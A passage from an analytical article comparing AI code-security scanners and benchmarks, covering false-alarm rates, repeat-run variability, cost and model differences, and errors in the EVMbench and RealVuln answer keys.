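| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B- |
| Always says "vulnerable" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |

Adding up the six real models gives two rates:

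Detection rate = 18 / 18 = 100%

False-alarm rate = 12 / 18 = 67%

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless code that a scanner wrongly flags. Subtracting it from the detection rate measures how well the scanner tells the two versions apart. The six models together score 33 percentage points. The imaginary scanner scores zero, as would one that flagged code by coin toss.

On the flawed function alone, the imaginary scanner ties with all six models at 100%, so a test without repaired code would reward it for reporting a flaw every time. Three of the models gave the same verdicts as the imaginary scanner in all six runs. They had described the original flaw correctly in the earlier test, so they were not answering blindly, but they failed to recognise that it was gone. They usually argued that a negative length could slip past the new check, but the type of number used there cannot be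 negative. Fort thinks the prompt may have nudged the models towards finding something.

Even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct alerts. ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* (2024) compares scanning to testing for a rare disease, because most code has no security flaw. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are vulnerable. A scanner that finds all 10 and clears 99% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 9%. At a false-alarm rate of 67%, it would raise about 6,660.

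Ordinary code would probably produce far fewer false alarms. A function repaired by adding one check looks almost identical to the flawed version, whereas *SastBench* (2026) notes that most harmless code is easy to dismiss. For its difficult harmless cases, the benchmark uses code that conventional scanners flagged, because easy cases make models look better than they are. AISLE's 67% also comes from a single function, so it is a reason for caution about these models, not an estimate of how they would do on a whole program.

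### A scanner that reads every file

Fort answered the haystack objection later in April with *System Over Model*. It introduces nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple harness that sends every file in a project through the same steps. A cheap model first writes a briefing on the file, covering, for example, where outside data enters. In a second request, the model looks for flaws using that briefing. It then reviews each finding over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code for a word or name, and gives the verdict in a final request. The model never runs the code or decides where to look next.

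Fort first retested the FreeBSD flaw. He ran six models, three of them new to the comparison, three times each on the 1,653-line file that contained the flaw and three times each on the repaired file. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs (72%) and reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18 (6%). The gap between the two rates had doubled, from 33 percentage points to 67.

Part of the improvement comes from the change of models. For the three models used in both tests (GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B), false alarms fell from 4 of 9 to 1 of 9 with the harness, but detection also fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9, so the gap between the two rates stayed at five ninths. But the harness was also working on a much longer piece of code. The false alarm counts are not quite comparable either. The replay counted only reports of this one flaw, so a model could have raised other false alarms about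 the repaired file and still had a perfect score.

The replay pointed the scanner at the right file. Fort argues that this makes no difference, since nano-analyzer treats each file separately and would give the same result for that file in a scan of the whole project. He is right about detection, but the replay doesn't show how many findings from the other files somebody would have to read.

A separate scan covered the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that line, went through about 35,000 files in ten hours, and hundreds of its findings passed its own review. AISLE took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and examined them with coding assistants. Fort writes that "a number of these" were real but doesn't say how many. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and prepared a fix, and the security team was investigating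 a memory error about 26 years old. Model fees for the whole project were under $100, not counting the time people spent on review.

So a cheap model can find new defects in a large, much-examined program without anyone telling it where they are. How it compares with Mythos is less clear. AISLE also scanned the OpenBSD kernel and reported some candidates, but Fort does not claim to have rediscovered the 27-year-old flaw, which most of the models had struggled with even with a hint. He also tried nano-analyzer on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had discovered earlier. It detected only a handful reliably, and he published detailed results for the one it handled best.

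### An outside run of the same scanner

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the pseudonymous researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's published scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files around the known flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, the scan produced 157 candidates, of which 30 survived review. Only one of the 30 was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. Gemma had dismissed the known flaw because of a length check that didn't exist. GPT-OSS-20b detected the flaw but judged it valid in only one of three review rounds, so the harness dropped it.

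After one scan each, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20b both seemed unable to find the flaw. When clearbluejar repeated the runs, Gemma caught it in 17 of 17 scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 tries. AISLE graded each model only once on the OpenBSD flaw, so those grades are open to the same doubt.

Repetition did not reduce the false alarms, so clearbluejar added a step in which the same model traced whether an attacker's input could reach each supposed flaw. This reduced Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. When clearbluejar fed in the known flaw separately, the new step kept it five times out of five. The remaining findings still needed checking by hand. Clearbluejar had also designed the step after reading Gemma's 30 findings, so it may work less well on other code.

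This is better evidence for AISLE's thesis than AISLE's own comparison with Mythos, because only the harness changed, not the model. But Fort's results also varied by model within the same harness. Qwen3 32B detected the FreeBSD flaw in one of three runs, and GPT-5.4 detected it in all three. GPT-5.4-nano detected the OpenSSL flaw in one of three runs, and GPT-5.4 in all three. These differences are rough because there were so few runs, but they give no reason to think the choice of model is unimportant.

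### Nine Mythos finds, searched for blind

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", tested public models on nine flaws from Anthropic's list of Mythos's discoveries. The blogger retrieved each program as it stood just before the fix and removed the version history. All nine flaws are believed to postdate the models' knowledge cutoffs. The blogger told each model which file to examine but not what was wrong with it, and let it read the rest of the program.

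The best models that completed the test, including GPT-5.5 and the much cheaper MiMo, found four of the nine. A version of Gemma 4 also reached four, but software crashes had given it extra attempts. GPT-5.5 Pro topped the chart with 50% because it found two of the four cases it tried before using up its $100 budget.

These scores are much lower than AISLE's eight out of eight, as expected when the models get no hints and a file instead of a function. They are also very imprecise. Each model had one run per flaw, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of four out of nine runs from about 19% to 73%, so the test can't show that a model that found four flaws is better than one that found two. The models also had internet access and could have looked up the flaws, though the blogger saw no sign that they had.

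Mythos never took this test, so scoring the result as nine for Mythos and four for everyone else would be a mistake. Mythos gets nine only because the blogger chose flaws that it had found. A rival that could find nine completely different flaws would have scored zero. The selection also helped the public models in one respect, because the blogger left out any flaw that Claude Opus couldn't identify even when told where and what it was.

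A model had to describe the actual flaw to get credit, so answering "vulnerable" was not enough. But the test included no repaired code, so it could not show how often a model would report a flaw in a file that had none.

The blogger also found, contrary to expectation, that no full coding agent did better than a basic harness, and a couple did worse while costing more. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a similar result for logic bugs, which rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. Of four ways to search for them with language models, the simplest worked best. Even if the system matters more than the model, a more elaborate system isn't necessarily better.

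### Patched copies of XBOW's challenges

ZeroPath included repaired code in a benchmark in November 2024, well before Mythos. The benchmark started from 104 small web applications belonging to XBOW, a company whose AI attacks running websites. Outside security-testing firms had written the applications (de Moor, 2024, *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*), and an attacker proved success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

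This design suited XBOW's product, which was not supposed to see the source code. But the applications contained many hints for a scanner that reads code. Comments and variable names referred to the flaw, and one challenge included a description of the type of attack and the defence it had to get around. ZeroPath deleted the descriptions, renamed files and removed some of the obvious names. It also made patched copies of 25 challenges, so that a scanner would lose credit for flagging a flaw that was no longer there.

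ZeroPath then compared its own scanner with three others. These are the results for conventional technical flaws:

| Scanner | Flaws detected | False alarms on patched copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath | 80.0% | 25.0% | 55.0 points |
| Semgrep | 57.1% | 45.0% | 12.1 points |
| Snyk | 40.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 points |
| Bearer | 5.7% | 0.0% | 5.7 points |

Semgrep's detection rate was well above Snyk's, but the two score nearly the same once false alarms on the patched copies are counted. On eight further challenges involving faulty permissions and business rules, ZeroPath found seven of the flaws, Semgrep found one and the other scanners found none. No scanner raised a false alarm on these eight.

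ZeroPath was testing its own product on a benchmark it had edited, and its numbers contain an error. It reports 31 technical challenges, but no whole number out of 31 comes to 57.1% or 5.7%. Both percentages fit 35 challenges, with 20 and 2 detected. The scripts are public, so others can check the results, but the products tested are now two years old.

ZeroPath also admits that some telling names remained, such as web addresses ending in "/xss" or "/sqli", which are abbreviations for two common kinds of attack. It argues that these names cannot have mattered much, because the patched copies had them too and its scanner raised few false alarms there. The few false alarms do show that the scanner wasn't simply flagging anything with a suspicious name. But a scanner can also use a name as a hint about what to check for, and if it then checks properly, it will find more flaws without raising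 more false alarms. To measure that effect, ZeroPath would have had to replace the names with neutral ones and run the scanners again.

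## Running different scanners on the same code under the same conditions

AISLE and ZeroPath were testing their own products, whereas Li and colleagues, who are university researchers, compared eleven tools made by others. Five are specialised AI tools, which combine a language model with a fixed procedure for finding certain kinds of flaw. Two, Codex and Claude Code, are general coding agents. The other four (CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and Clang Static Analyzer) are traditional analysers that use no language model. The researchers tested the tools on 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ programs and 155 in Java, and then on 24 live projects or parts of projects.

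### Changing the model, then the harness

The developers of the specialised tools had used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, so Li and colleagues ran each tool with both its original model and GPT-5.4. They kept the original models because a tool's prompts may not suit a model they weren't written for.

Codex also ran on GPT-5.4. Comparing a tool's two results shows the effect of changing the model, and comparing its GPT-5.4 result with Codex's shows the effect of changing the harness. The table counts only flaws of the kinds each specialised tool covers.

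| Specialised tool | Known flaws | Found with original model | Found with GPT-5.4 | Found by Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit (C and C++) | 110 | 0 | 2 | 66 |
| KNighter (C and C++) | 110 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| IRIS (Java) | 105 | 43 | 33 | 60 |
| LLMDFA (Java) | 39 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| INFERROI (Java) | 50 | 31 | 33 | 39 |

The newer model barely helped the specialised tools find more flaws. IRIS found ten fewer with it, though its warnings also fell from 801 to 443. Changing the harness made a much bigger difference, except for INFERROI, which detects only files and other resources that a program opens and never closes.

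Li and colleagues blame the specialised tools' rigid procedures. RepoAudit, for example, has the model describe a path through the program in a set format, then applies fixed rules to that description. RepoAudit misses the flaw if the description is incomplete or the software can't read it. Codex can choose which files to open and what to search for.

But some of the gap came from missing information. To find a memory leak, a tool must identify which functions reserve memory and which release it, and developers of large projects often write their own. The researchers gave four of the tools a complete list of these functions for the 50 memory-leak cases. RepoAudit then found 24 leaks instead of none, and Codex found 45 instead of 34, so the gap between them shrank from 34 to 21. RepoAudit would do better for a developer who had set it up for the project, but Li and colleagues point out that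 the setup takes specialist knowledge.

Claude Code found 192 of the 265 flaws (72%), and Codex found 165 (62%). The best traditional analysers were CodeQL, which found 37 (14%), and SpotBugs, which found 15% of the Java flaws. Claude Code's lead over Codex came entirely from Java. We can't tell whether the model or the harness caused that lead, because the two agents differ in both.

A test by the vendor Fluid Attacks produced almost the opposite ranking. In *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*, Moya reports that Codex and Claude Code missed more than 90 of 100 real vulnerabilities, while the company's own AI scanner caught 72% in its best configuration. The test used short pieces of code, half of them harmless lookalikes, and gave the agents a single detailed prompt. The agents raised almost no false alarms, so they may have reported only what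 they were sure of. A coding agent's recall evidently depends heavily on the task and the instructions.

### How the researchers judged 6,442 warnings

On the live projects, Li and colleagues measured the false discovery rate, the share of a tool's warnings that are false:

False discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision

The researchers took up to 300 warnings per tool from each project, 6,442 in all. Examining just 355 by hand took more than 150 hours, so they gave Codex each warning with the project's code and asked whether it pointed to a true vulnerability. They checked 621 of Codex's verdicts themselves and found 94% correct.

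Codex rejected 5,896 (92%) of the warnings. The specialised tools had false discovery rates of 79% to 100%, depending on the language and model, and the traditional analysers had rates of 77% to 100%. Claude Code's rates were 74% for C and C++ and 82% for Java. Codex's own rates were the lowest, at 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java.

Codex therefore judged its own warnings as well as those of the other tools. Leniency towards its own warnings is probably not a serious problem, because the researchers checked up to five accepted and five rejected warnings per tool and repository. Codex had raised only 44 warnings, so their sample must have included most of these.

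The treatment of the other tools is harder to check. If another tool reported a real flaw that Codex could not recognise, Codex would have counted the report as a false alarm. The researchers reviewed only 424 of Codex's 5,896 rejections.

A tool with a low false discovery rate can still find fewer flaws than other tools. Codex classified 35 of its own 44 warnings as real, and 28 of Claude Code's 131. CodeQL's sample contained about 125 real flaws, more than three times as many as Codex reported, but a developer would have had to read 829 warnings to find them.

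### Cost and effort

Codex cost an average of $5.38 per live project and Claude Code $9.67. Claude Code was cheaper per warning ($1.77, against $2.93 for Codex), but most of its warnings were false. Per warning judged real, Codex cost about $3.70 and Claude Code about $8.30.

The researchers set no spending limit, and RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 cost $85 per project, so a small budget can't explain its poor results. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, RepoAudit cost $1,248 on a single project. LLMDFA took more than a day per project on average with either model. The traditional analysers had no model fees, and CodeQL took about 21 minutes.

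Because of the expense, Li and colleagues ran each AI configuration only once. Chance can't explain why Codex found 66 flaws in the C and C++ programs and RepoAudit found two. But Codex's lead of 66 to 65 over Claude Code on the same programs is no evidence that Codex is better, and IRIS's drop from 43 to 33 could be partly chance.

Even when testers use the same harness, the ranking of models can depend on how much reasoning they pay for. Ubl and Dodds (2026), in *DeepsecBench*, describe a test by the web-hosting company Vercel on one undisclosed open-source codebase with 231 known flaws. Vercel ran each model three times, most of them at two effort settings, and published the median. These are the results for the two leading models:

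| Model and effort setting | Recall | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 24.7% | $32 | 47 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 21.2% | $18 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 28.1% | $128 | 2 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 30.7% | $56 | 3 h 39 min |

Claude found more vulnerabilities than GPT at the medium setting, but GPT found more when each ran at its highest listed setting. Even at the same named setting, budgets can differ, and Claude's medium run cost nearly twice as much as GPT's. Testers can give each model the same money, time or number of tokens, but the winner could depend on which they choose.

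### Echo's three models and 121 issues

In November 2026, Echo gave GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) the same harness, code version and validation process, according to a company press release that IT Business Net reprinted as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). Each model searched each of three widely used open-source packages once, according to Smith's *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (2026).

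The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker could not reach, leaving 121 distinct issues (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three.

Yuval Saggie, a security researcher at Echo, concluded that asking which model is best is "the wrong question" because different models find different flaws. Echo sells a service that runs several models, so it benefits from this conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but the overlap figures do not establish it.

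Suppose the three models are equally good, and each has the same chance q of finding each of N issues in a single run, independently of the others. The expected numbers are then:

Found by one model: 3Nq(1 − q)²

Found by two models: 3Nq²(1 − q)

Found by all three: Nq³

With N = 288 and q = 1/6, these come to 100, 20 and 1.3, almost exactly Echo's result. Three runs of one erratic model could have produced the same pattern. The calculation is too simple, because some flaws are easier to find than others and models of equal ability would tend to agree on the easy ones. But it shows that a small overlap does not prove that the models have different abilities.

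Smith's article describes a flaw that only Mythos found, but chance could explain why GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed it. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol examined it while looking for another kind of attack. Either model might have searched differently on a second run.

Repeat runs would help separate the two explanations. The overlap between two lists of findings can be measured as:

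Overlap = findings on both lists / distinct findings on either list

The overlap between two of Echo's models averages about 9%. If two runs of Mythos also overlapped by about 9%, chance alone could explain the low overlap between models. If the two runs overlapped by 60%, most of the disagreement would come from differences between the models.

Figures from Galea Curmi and Wilde's study of one production codebase imply that two runs of the same model with the same prompt overlapped by 36% to 82%. If Echo's models were that consistent, chance could not explain an overlap of 9%, so the models probably do differ. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different code, harnesses and models. Echo would need to repeat its runs to show how much its models differ.

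Differences in how agents organise their search can also reduce the overlap between their findings. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated through a shared forum found largely different vulnerabilities from agents that worked independently.

### What counted as an issue

The overlap also depends on how testers decide that two findings are the same. *AI Experiment Notes*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes running three unnamed models once each on one program. Their lists contained 15, 13 and 13 issues, but the longest list counted similar problems separately for each place or path where they occurred. Splitting findings this way raises a model's count and can make its list look less like the others.

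Japan AISI suggests that starting with the issues that several models report may be effective. However, only one of the eight original findings that all three models flagged survived Echo's filtering. Models can make the same mistake, such as reporting documented behaviour as a flaw.

Echo also judged its own test. It has not named the packages because it is still reporting the flaws to their maintainers, so outsiders can't yet check the results. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit each of these. It confirmed 31 as high severity, found that 11 did less damage than claimed, and failed to exploit the other 13. Echo reported in its press release that 26% were confirmed, which is 31 out of all 121 issues, including those that no model had rated high or critical. Saggie considers 31 out of 55, or 56%, the fairer measure.

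GLM-5.3 wrote the test exploits for all three models' findings, so a weakness in GLM-5.3 could have affected the verdicts on the other models' findings. If it failed to write a working exploit for a real flaw, the flaw would have counted as a failure for the model that found it.

Echo also spent different amounts on each model, about $303 on Mythos, $30 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 on GLM-5.3. Mythos had the most findings that passed validation, but for the same money Echo could have run GLM-5.3 thirteen times, and a comparison at equal cost might have had a different winner. PentesterLab reports that the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and that combining the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models.

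### How repeatable is a scan?

Snyk, which sells a conventional scanner called Snyk Code, has published a larger test of repeatability (Snyk, 2026). The company ran Snyk Code and five configurations of Claude models five times on each of ten small JavaScript applications, for a total of 300 runs. All 44 reference findings came from Snyk Code, so the scanner's score of 100% means only that it reproduced its own output, as Snyk acknowledges.

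When a Claude configuration found something on Snyk's list, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 findings, or 85%). The configurations also reported 161 findings that were not on the list. Only 22 of these (14%) appeared in all five runs, and 80 (50%) appeared just once.

Snyk's matching rules probably exaggerate this contrast. A finding matched the list if it named the right type of flaw, even in the wrong file. A finding outside the list counted as repeated only if the type, file and line were all the same. A model that reported one flaw at slightly different lines would therefore seem to have found several flaws once each.

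A finding that appears in every run can still be wrong. In one application, all 25 Claude runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database command, but the function printed the command without running it. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed, and Snyk thinks it is probably real.

Repeatability also varied greatly between models. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only five findings outside the list, and all five appeared in at least two runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 60, of which 37 appeared only once. The largest application had fewer than 400 lines of code, so a model could read all of it. On a bigger program, where each run may open different files, chance is likely to affect the results more.

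### Contrast Security's 5%

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* measured agreement between different scanners, and between repeated runs of the same scanner, on a 50,000-line Java application. One scanner was a simple set of checks using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another used the same model with a team of specialised agents. The third was Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, which used Claude Opus 4.7. Together they reported 59 distinct findings, and only three of these (5%) appeared in all three scanners' results.

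The 5% does not measure disagreement between models, because the harnesses differed and, in one case, so did the model. It also depends on how many findings each scanner reported. The team of agents reported only eight, so all three scanners could have agreed on at most 8 of the 59 findings, or 14%.

Contrast then repeated the scans. Three runs of the simple scanner shared 6 of about 35 distinct findings (17%), and three runs with Opus shared 7 of about 28 (25%). Different scanners therefore agreed less than repeated runs of the same one, which suggests that differences between the scanners caused some of their disagreement. But three runs of one scanner still disagreed on at least three quarters of the findings, so rerunning a single scanner might have produced much of the same disagreement.

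These percentages are rough because Contrast's counts do not add up. The three scanners returned 63 findings in total, but the reported overlaps would require 79. Contrast may have split or merged some findings before comparing them. Contrast sells software that monitors applications while they run, and it uses the results to argue that companies need such monitoring as well as AI scans.

Most of the 59 findings may also have been false alarms, and scanners that disagree about false alarms are not necessarily missing real flaws that the others found. The scanners agreed more on Contrast's two clearest real flaws than on the average finding. The team of agents and Claude Security both reported them, and only the simple scanner missed them.

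### The same faults in fuzzing research

Fuzzing is random too, so researchers who compare fuzzers have faced these problems before. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) reviewed 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. Many papers relied on single runs or did not test whether a difference could be due to chance. Others used unsuitable baselines or gave the fuzzers too little time. The review's own experiments showed that such faults could lead to wrong conclusions.

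Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues examined 150 newer papers in *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024). Many still did not follow the advice about statistical tests. Some researchers had also obtained CVEs of questionable quality for flaws their fuzzers found, which is another reason not to rank tools by CVE count.

Single runs are the most common of these faults in the AI comparisons, and they matter most where the differences are small. Unequal spending is a problem for Echo's count of which model found the most. Weak baselines are harder to spot, because a tool's default settings may be the ones most people use and still be far from its best. An example is running RepoAudit without a list of the project's memory functions.

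Repeating a test can be inexpensive. By Echo's figures, five runs of all three models on its packages would have cost about $1,800 in model fees. Most of the extra work would have been validating the findings.

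## EVMbench and RealVuln: when the answer key is wrong or partial

A benchmark's answer key defines in advance which flaws count, so testers don't have to validate each finding. However, errors in the key make the scores wrong. EVMbench and RealVuln were both released in early 2026, but EVMbench ignores findings outside the key, while RealVuln counts them as false alarms.

### How EVMbench scores detection

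EVMbench tests AI agents on smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. An attacker who exploits a flaw can take the money at once, and the loss usually can't be reversed. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks: finding flaws, repairing them and exploiting them. OpenAI built the benchmark with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm.

When EVMbench was released in February 2026, its answer key contained 120 high-severity flaws from 40 audits. Most came from Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code within a set time. Others came from audits of Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* also mentions tasks based on unreleased contracts, presumably the Tempo ones.

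For the detection task, an agent reads the code without internet access and reports any flaw that could cause a loss of funds. According to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), a second language model, the judge, then compares the whole report with each entry in the answer key, one at a time, and decides whether the report includes that flaw. A reported flaw matches an entry only if both describe the same mistake in the same part of the code and the same repair would fix both. The agent's score is its recall, and the best agent at launch scored 45.6%.

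*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, March 2026) tested the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, on altered versions of the original audit reports. GPT-5 accepted all 120 findings that still described the right flaw and wrongly accepted 3 of the 120 that no longer did. It therefore reliably compares a report with the answer key, at least when the report resembles the original, but it does not check whether the key is right.

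Findings outside the answer key don't affect the score. OpenAI acknowledges it has no reliable way to tell whether such a finding is a flaw the human auditors missed or a false alarm. Scoring this way is fair to an agent that finds something new, but as Peng and colleagues point out, an agent could also score well by over-reporting.

### OpenZeppelin's audit

OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, published a review of EVMbench on 2 March. Its first complaint was contamination. Most of the audit reports behind the answer key date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenZeppelin gives knowledge cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both models had probably seen many of the answers in training.

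EVMbench includes a canary string, distinctive text that lets developers recognise the benchmark's files and leave them out of future training data. The string can't remove what a model has already learned, and it won't keep the original audit reports out of future training, since they were public before the benchmark existed and presumably don't contain it.

Nobody has shown that memory raised the EVMbench scores. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 code repositories predate August 2025. They also tested agents on the flaws behind 22 attacks that took place after the models' release, and seven of the eight configurations did better on these than on EVMbench. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found 13 of 20 (65%), compared with 47.5% on EVMbench. But each new case had a single flaw that an attacker had already exploited, so these flaws may have been easier to spot.

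OpenZeppelin then checked entries from audits dated after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have memorised. It judged four of the high-severity entries invalid because the attacks they described do not work. One entry claimed that a user could cancel an order twice and get two refunds. But the first cancellation erases a field that the code checks before allowing another, so the second attempt fails. Another assumed that a subtraction could go below zero and wrap around to a huge number, but the contract's version of the Solidity programming language stops any transaction in which that happens.

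OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing its own AI security tools, so it stood to gain from criticising a rival's benchmark. However, its objections refer to particular lines and language rules that anyone can check, and do not depend on opinions about severity.

The audit gives less support to OpenZeppelin's wider criticism of public contest data. All four invalid entries were in the Tempo tasks, not among the Code4rena findings. OpenZeppelin reviewed only part of the benchmark, which it chose for its recent dates, so these four entries can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole answer key. The Tempo tasks were useful because models were unlikely to have seen the answers, but fewer outsiders had been able to check those answers.

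### How an invalid entry penalises a careful scanner

A scanner that doesn't trace the code might detect that a user can cancel an order for a refund, and report that the refund could happen twice. A scanner that does trace it would find that the second attempt must fail, and report nothing. EVMbench would credit the first scanner with finding a flaw and mark the second as having missed one.

Suppose a scanner found every real flaw in the key and made no mistakes. With four invalid entries among 120, its recall would be:

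116 / 120 = 96.7%

A scanner that also reported the key's four invalid entries would score 100%. If the benchmark measured precision too, those four false alarms would count as true positives.

Four invalid entries are enough to change some rankings. Peng and colleagues ran 26 combinations of model, harness and settings on the 120 flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 57, and its lead of 12 is too large for four entries to erase. The next three combinations found 45, 43 and 42. If four of the second-place combination's 45 came from invalid entries and the two behind it had none, it would drop to fourth. Most combinations ran only once, so chance could also have changed their order.

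### 120 flaws or 117?

OpenAI originally reported 120 flaws, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*. Its announcement now gives 117, without explaining the change or mentioning the audit. Removing the four disputed entries would leave 116, so OpenAI has not simply accepted all of OpenZeppelin's verdicts. Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have replied publicly. OpenAI does sometimes abandon flawed benchmarks. Five days after releasing EVMbench, it published *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which rejects that popular coding benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked answers.

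Other testers have kept using the larger key. Nethermind scored its product against 120 flaws in April, and *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) used the same number in September. A scanner with 80 correct findings would score 66.7% against the 120 entries, and 68.4% against the corrected key of 117 if it had missed all three of the removed entries. Block's benchmarking software records a fingerprint of the answer key with each score and warns users who compare scores from different versions of the key.

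### RealVuln: one table, two winners

Pellew and Raza tested 15 scanners on RealVuln's 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects. Three were traditional analysers, ten were general language models with tools for exploring code, and two were specialised AI systems. Besides its 676 vulnerabilities, the key contains 120 traps, pieces of harmless code that look dangerous. These are the results for eight of the scanners:

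| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rank on F1 | F3 | Rank on F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | 0.524 | 6 | 0.730 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% | 0.609 | 1 | 0.517 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 49.1% | 0.601 | 2 | 0.510 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 45.6% | 0.578 | 3 | 0.477 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 92.7% | 26.3% | 0.410 | 10 | 0.284 | 10 |
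| Semgrep | 20.5% | 17.5% | 0.189 | 13 | 0.177 | 12 |
| Snyk | 28.2% | 16.7% | 0.210 | 12 | 0.174 | 13 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | 60.5% | 7.7% | 0.137 | 14 | 0.084 | 14 |

Kolega.Dev, which Pellew and Raza's company sells, moves from sixth on F1 to first on F3, and Semgrep overtakes Snyk. To find where Kolega.Dev overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6, it helps to rewrite the F score as:

F_β = (1 + β²) / (1/P + β²/R)

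For any given β, the scanner with the smaller denominator wins. The two scanners tie when:

1/0.388 + β²/0.809 = 1/0.785 + β²/0.498

This gives β² of about 1.7, or β of about 1.3. Kolega.Dev therefore wins if recall has more than about 1.7 times the weight of precision. F3 gives recall nine times the weight.

The rates imply that Kolega.Dev found about 547 of the 676 vulnerabilities and raised about 860 false alarms, while Claude Sonnet found about 337 and raised about 90. Someone who switched from Claude to Kolega.Dev would have to read three to four more false alarms for each extra vulnerability found.

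Pellew and Raza's table does not support their claim that specialised scanners beat general models, and general models beat traditional analysers, whichever F score they use. Five general models beat Kolega.Dev on F1, and the other specialised system, SecLab, comes 14th on both F1 and F3. SecLab examines only three to five kinds of threat in each project, so it could not have found most of the flaws in the key.

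As in DARPA's final, failures to finish lowered some scores. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 19 of the 26 projects and Sonnet 23. Every flaw in an unfinished project counts as missed in the main scores. If the flaws were spread evenly across projects, Opus found about 62% of those in the projects it completed and Sonnet about 56%.

F scores don't reflect how much each flaw matters, so Block marks each entry in its answer key as one that a scanner must, should or may find. In a test of three prompts on one program, Block's default prompt had the highest F1, 0.88 against 0.79 for the others. But it was the only one with less than 100% recall on the 13 "must" flaws, because it sometimes missed a flaw that lets an attacker forge login tokens.

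### Familiar projects and traps

RealVuln's projects are probably in models' training data, as Pellew and Raza acknowledge. The projects are public and people use them to teach security, so explanations of their flaws are likely to be public too. RealVuln accepts such walkthroughs as one source of evidence for its labels, so a model trained on them may have been trained on part of the answer key.

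Pellew and Raza note that programmers wrote the projects before language models were widely used to produce code, and suggest that this reduces concern about contamination. This means the tested models did not write the code, but older code has also had more time to enter training data.

They also argue that the traps help. One is a login function that passes a user's input to a database query. It resembles an SQL injection, but the database library makes the input safe. A model that remembers only that a project is full of SQL injections might report this function as a flaw. The traps are less likely to expose a model that remembers the exact location of each flaw, because it could report those flaws and leave the traps alone, which would raise both its recall and its precision.

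Traditional analysers gain nothing from walkthroughs, so the language models' memory of them could explain some of the gap between the two kinds of scanner. On SQL injection, for instance, the models' recall was 95% and the analysers' was 32%. Much of this gap may reflect real skill, and testing the scanners on projects unfamiliar to the models would show how much. Pellew and Raza plan to add projects published after the models' training cutoffs.

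### Real flaws outside the key

RealVuln counts a finding as correct if it names the right file, an accepted type of flaw and a line within ten lines of those listed. Any finding that matches no entry counts as a false positive. A scanner therefore loses precision when it finds a real flaw the labellers missed, and can lose both precision and recall when it reports a listed flaw at a different place in the code.

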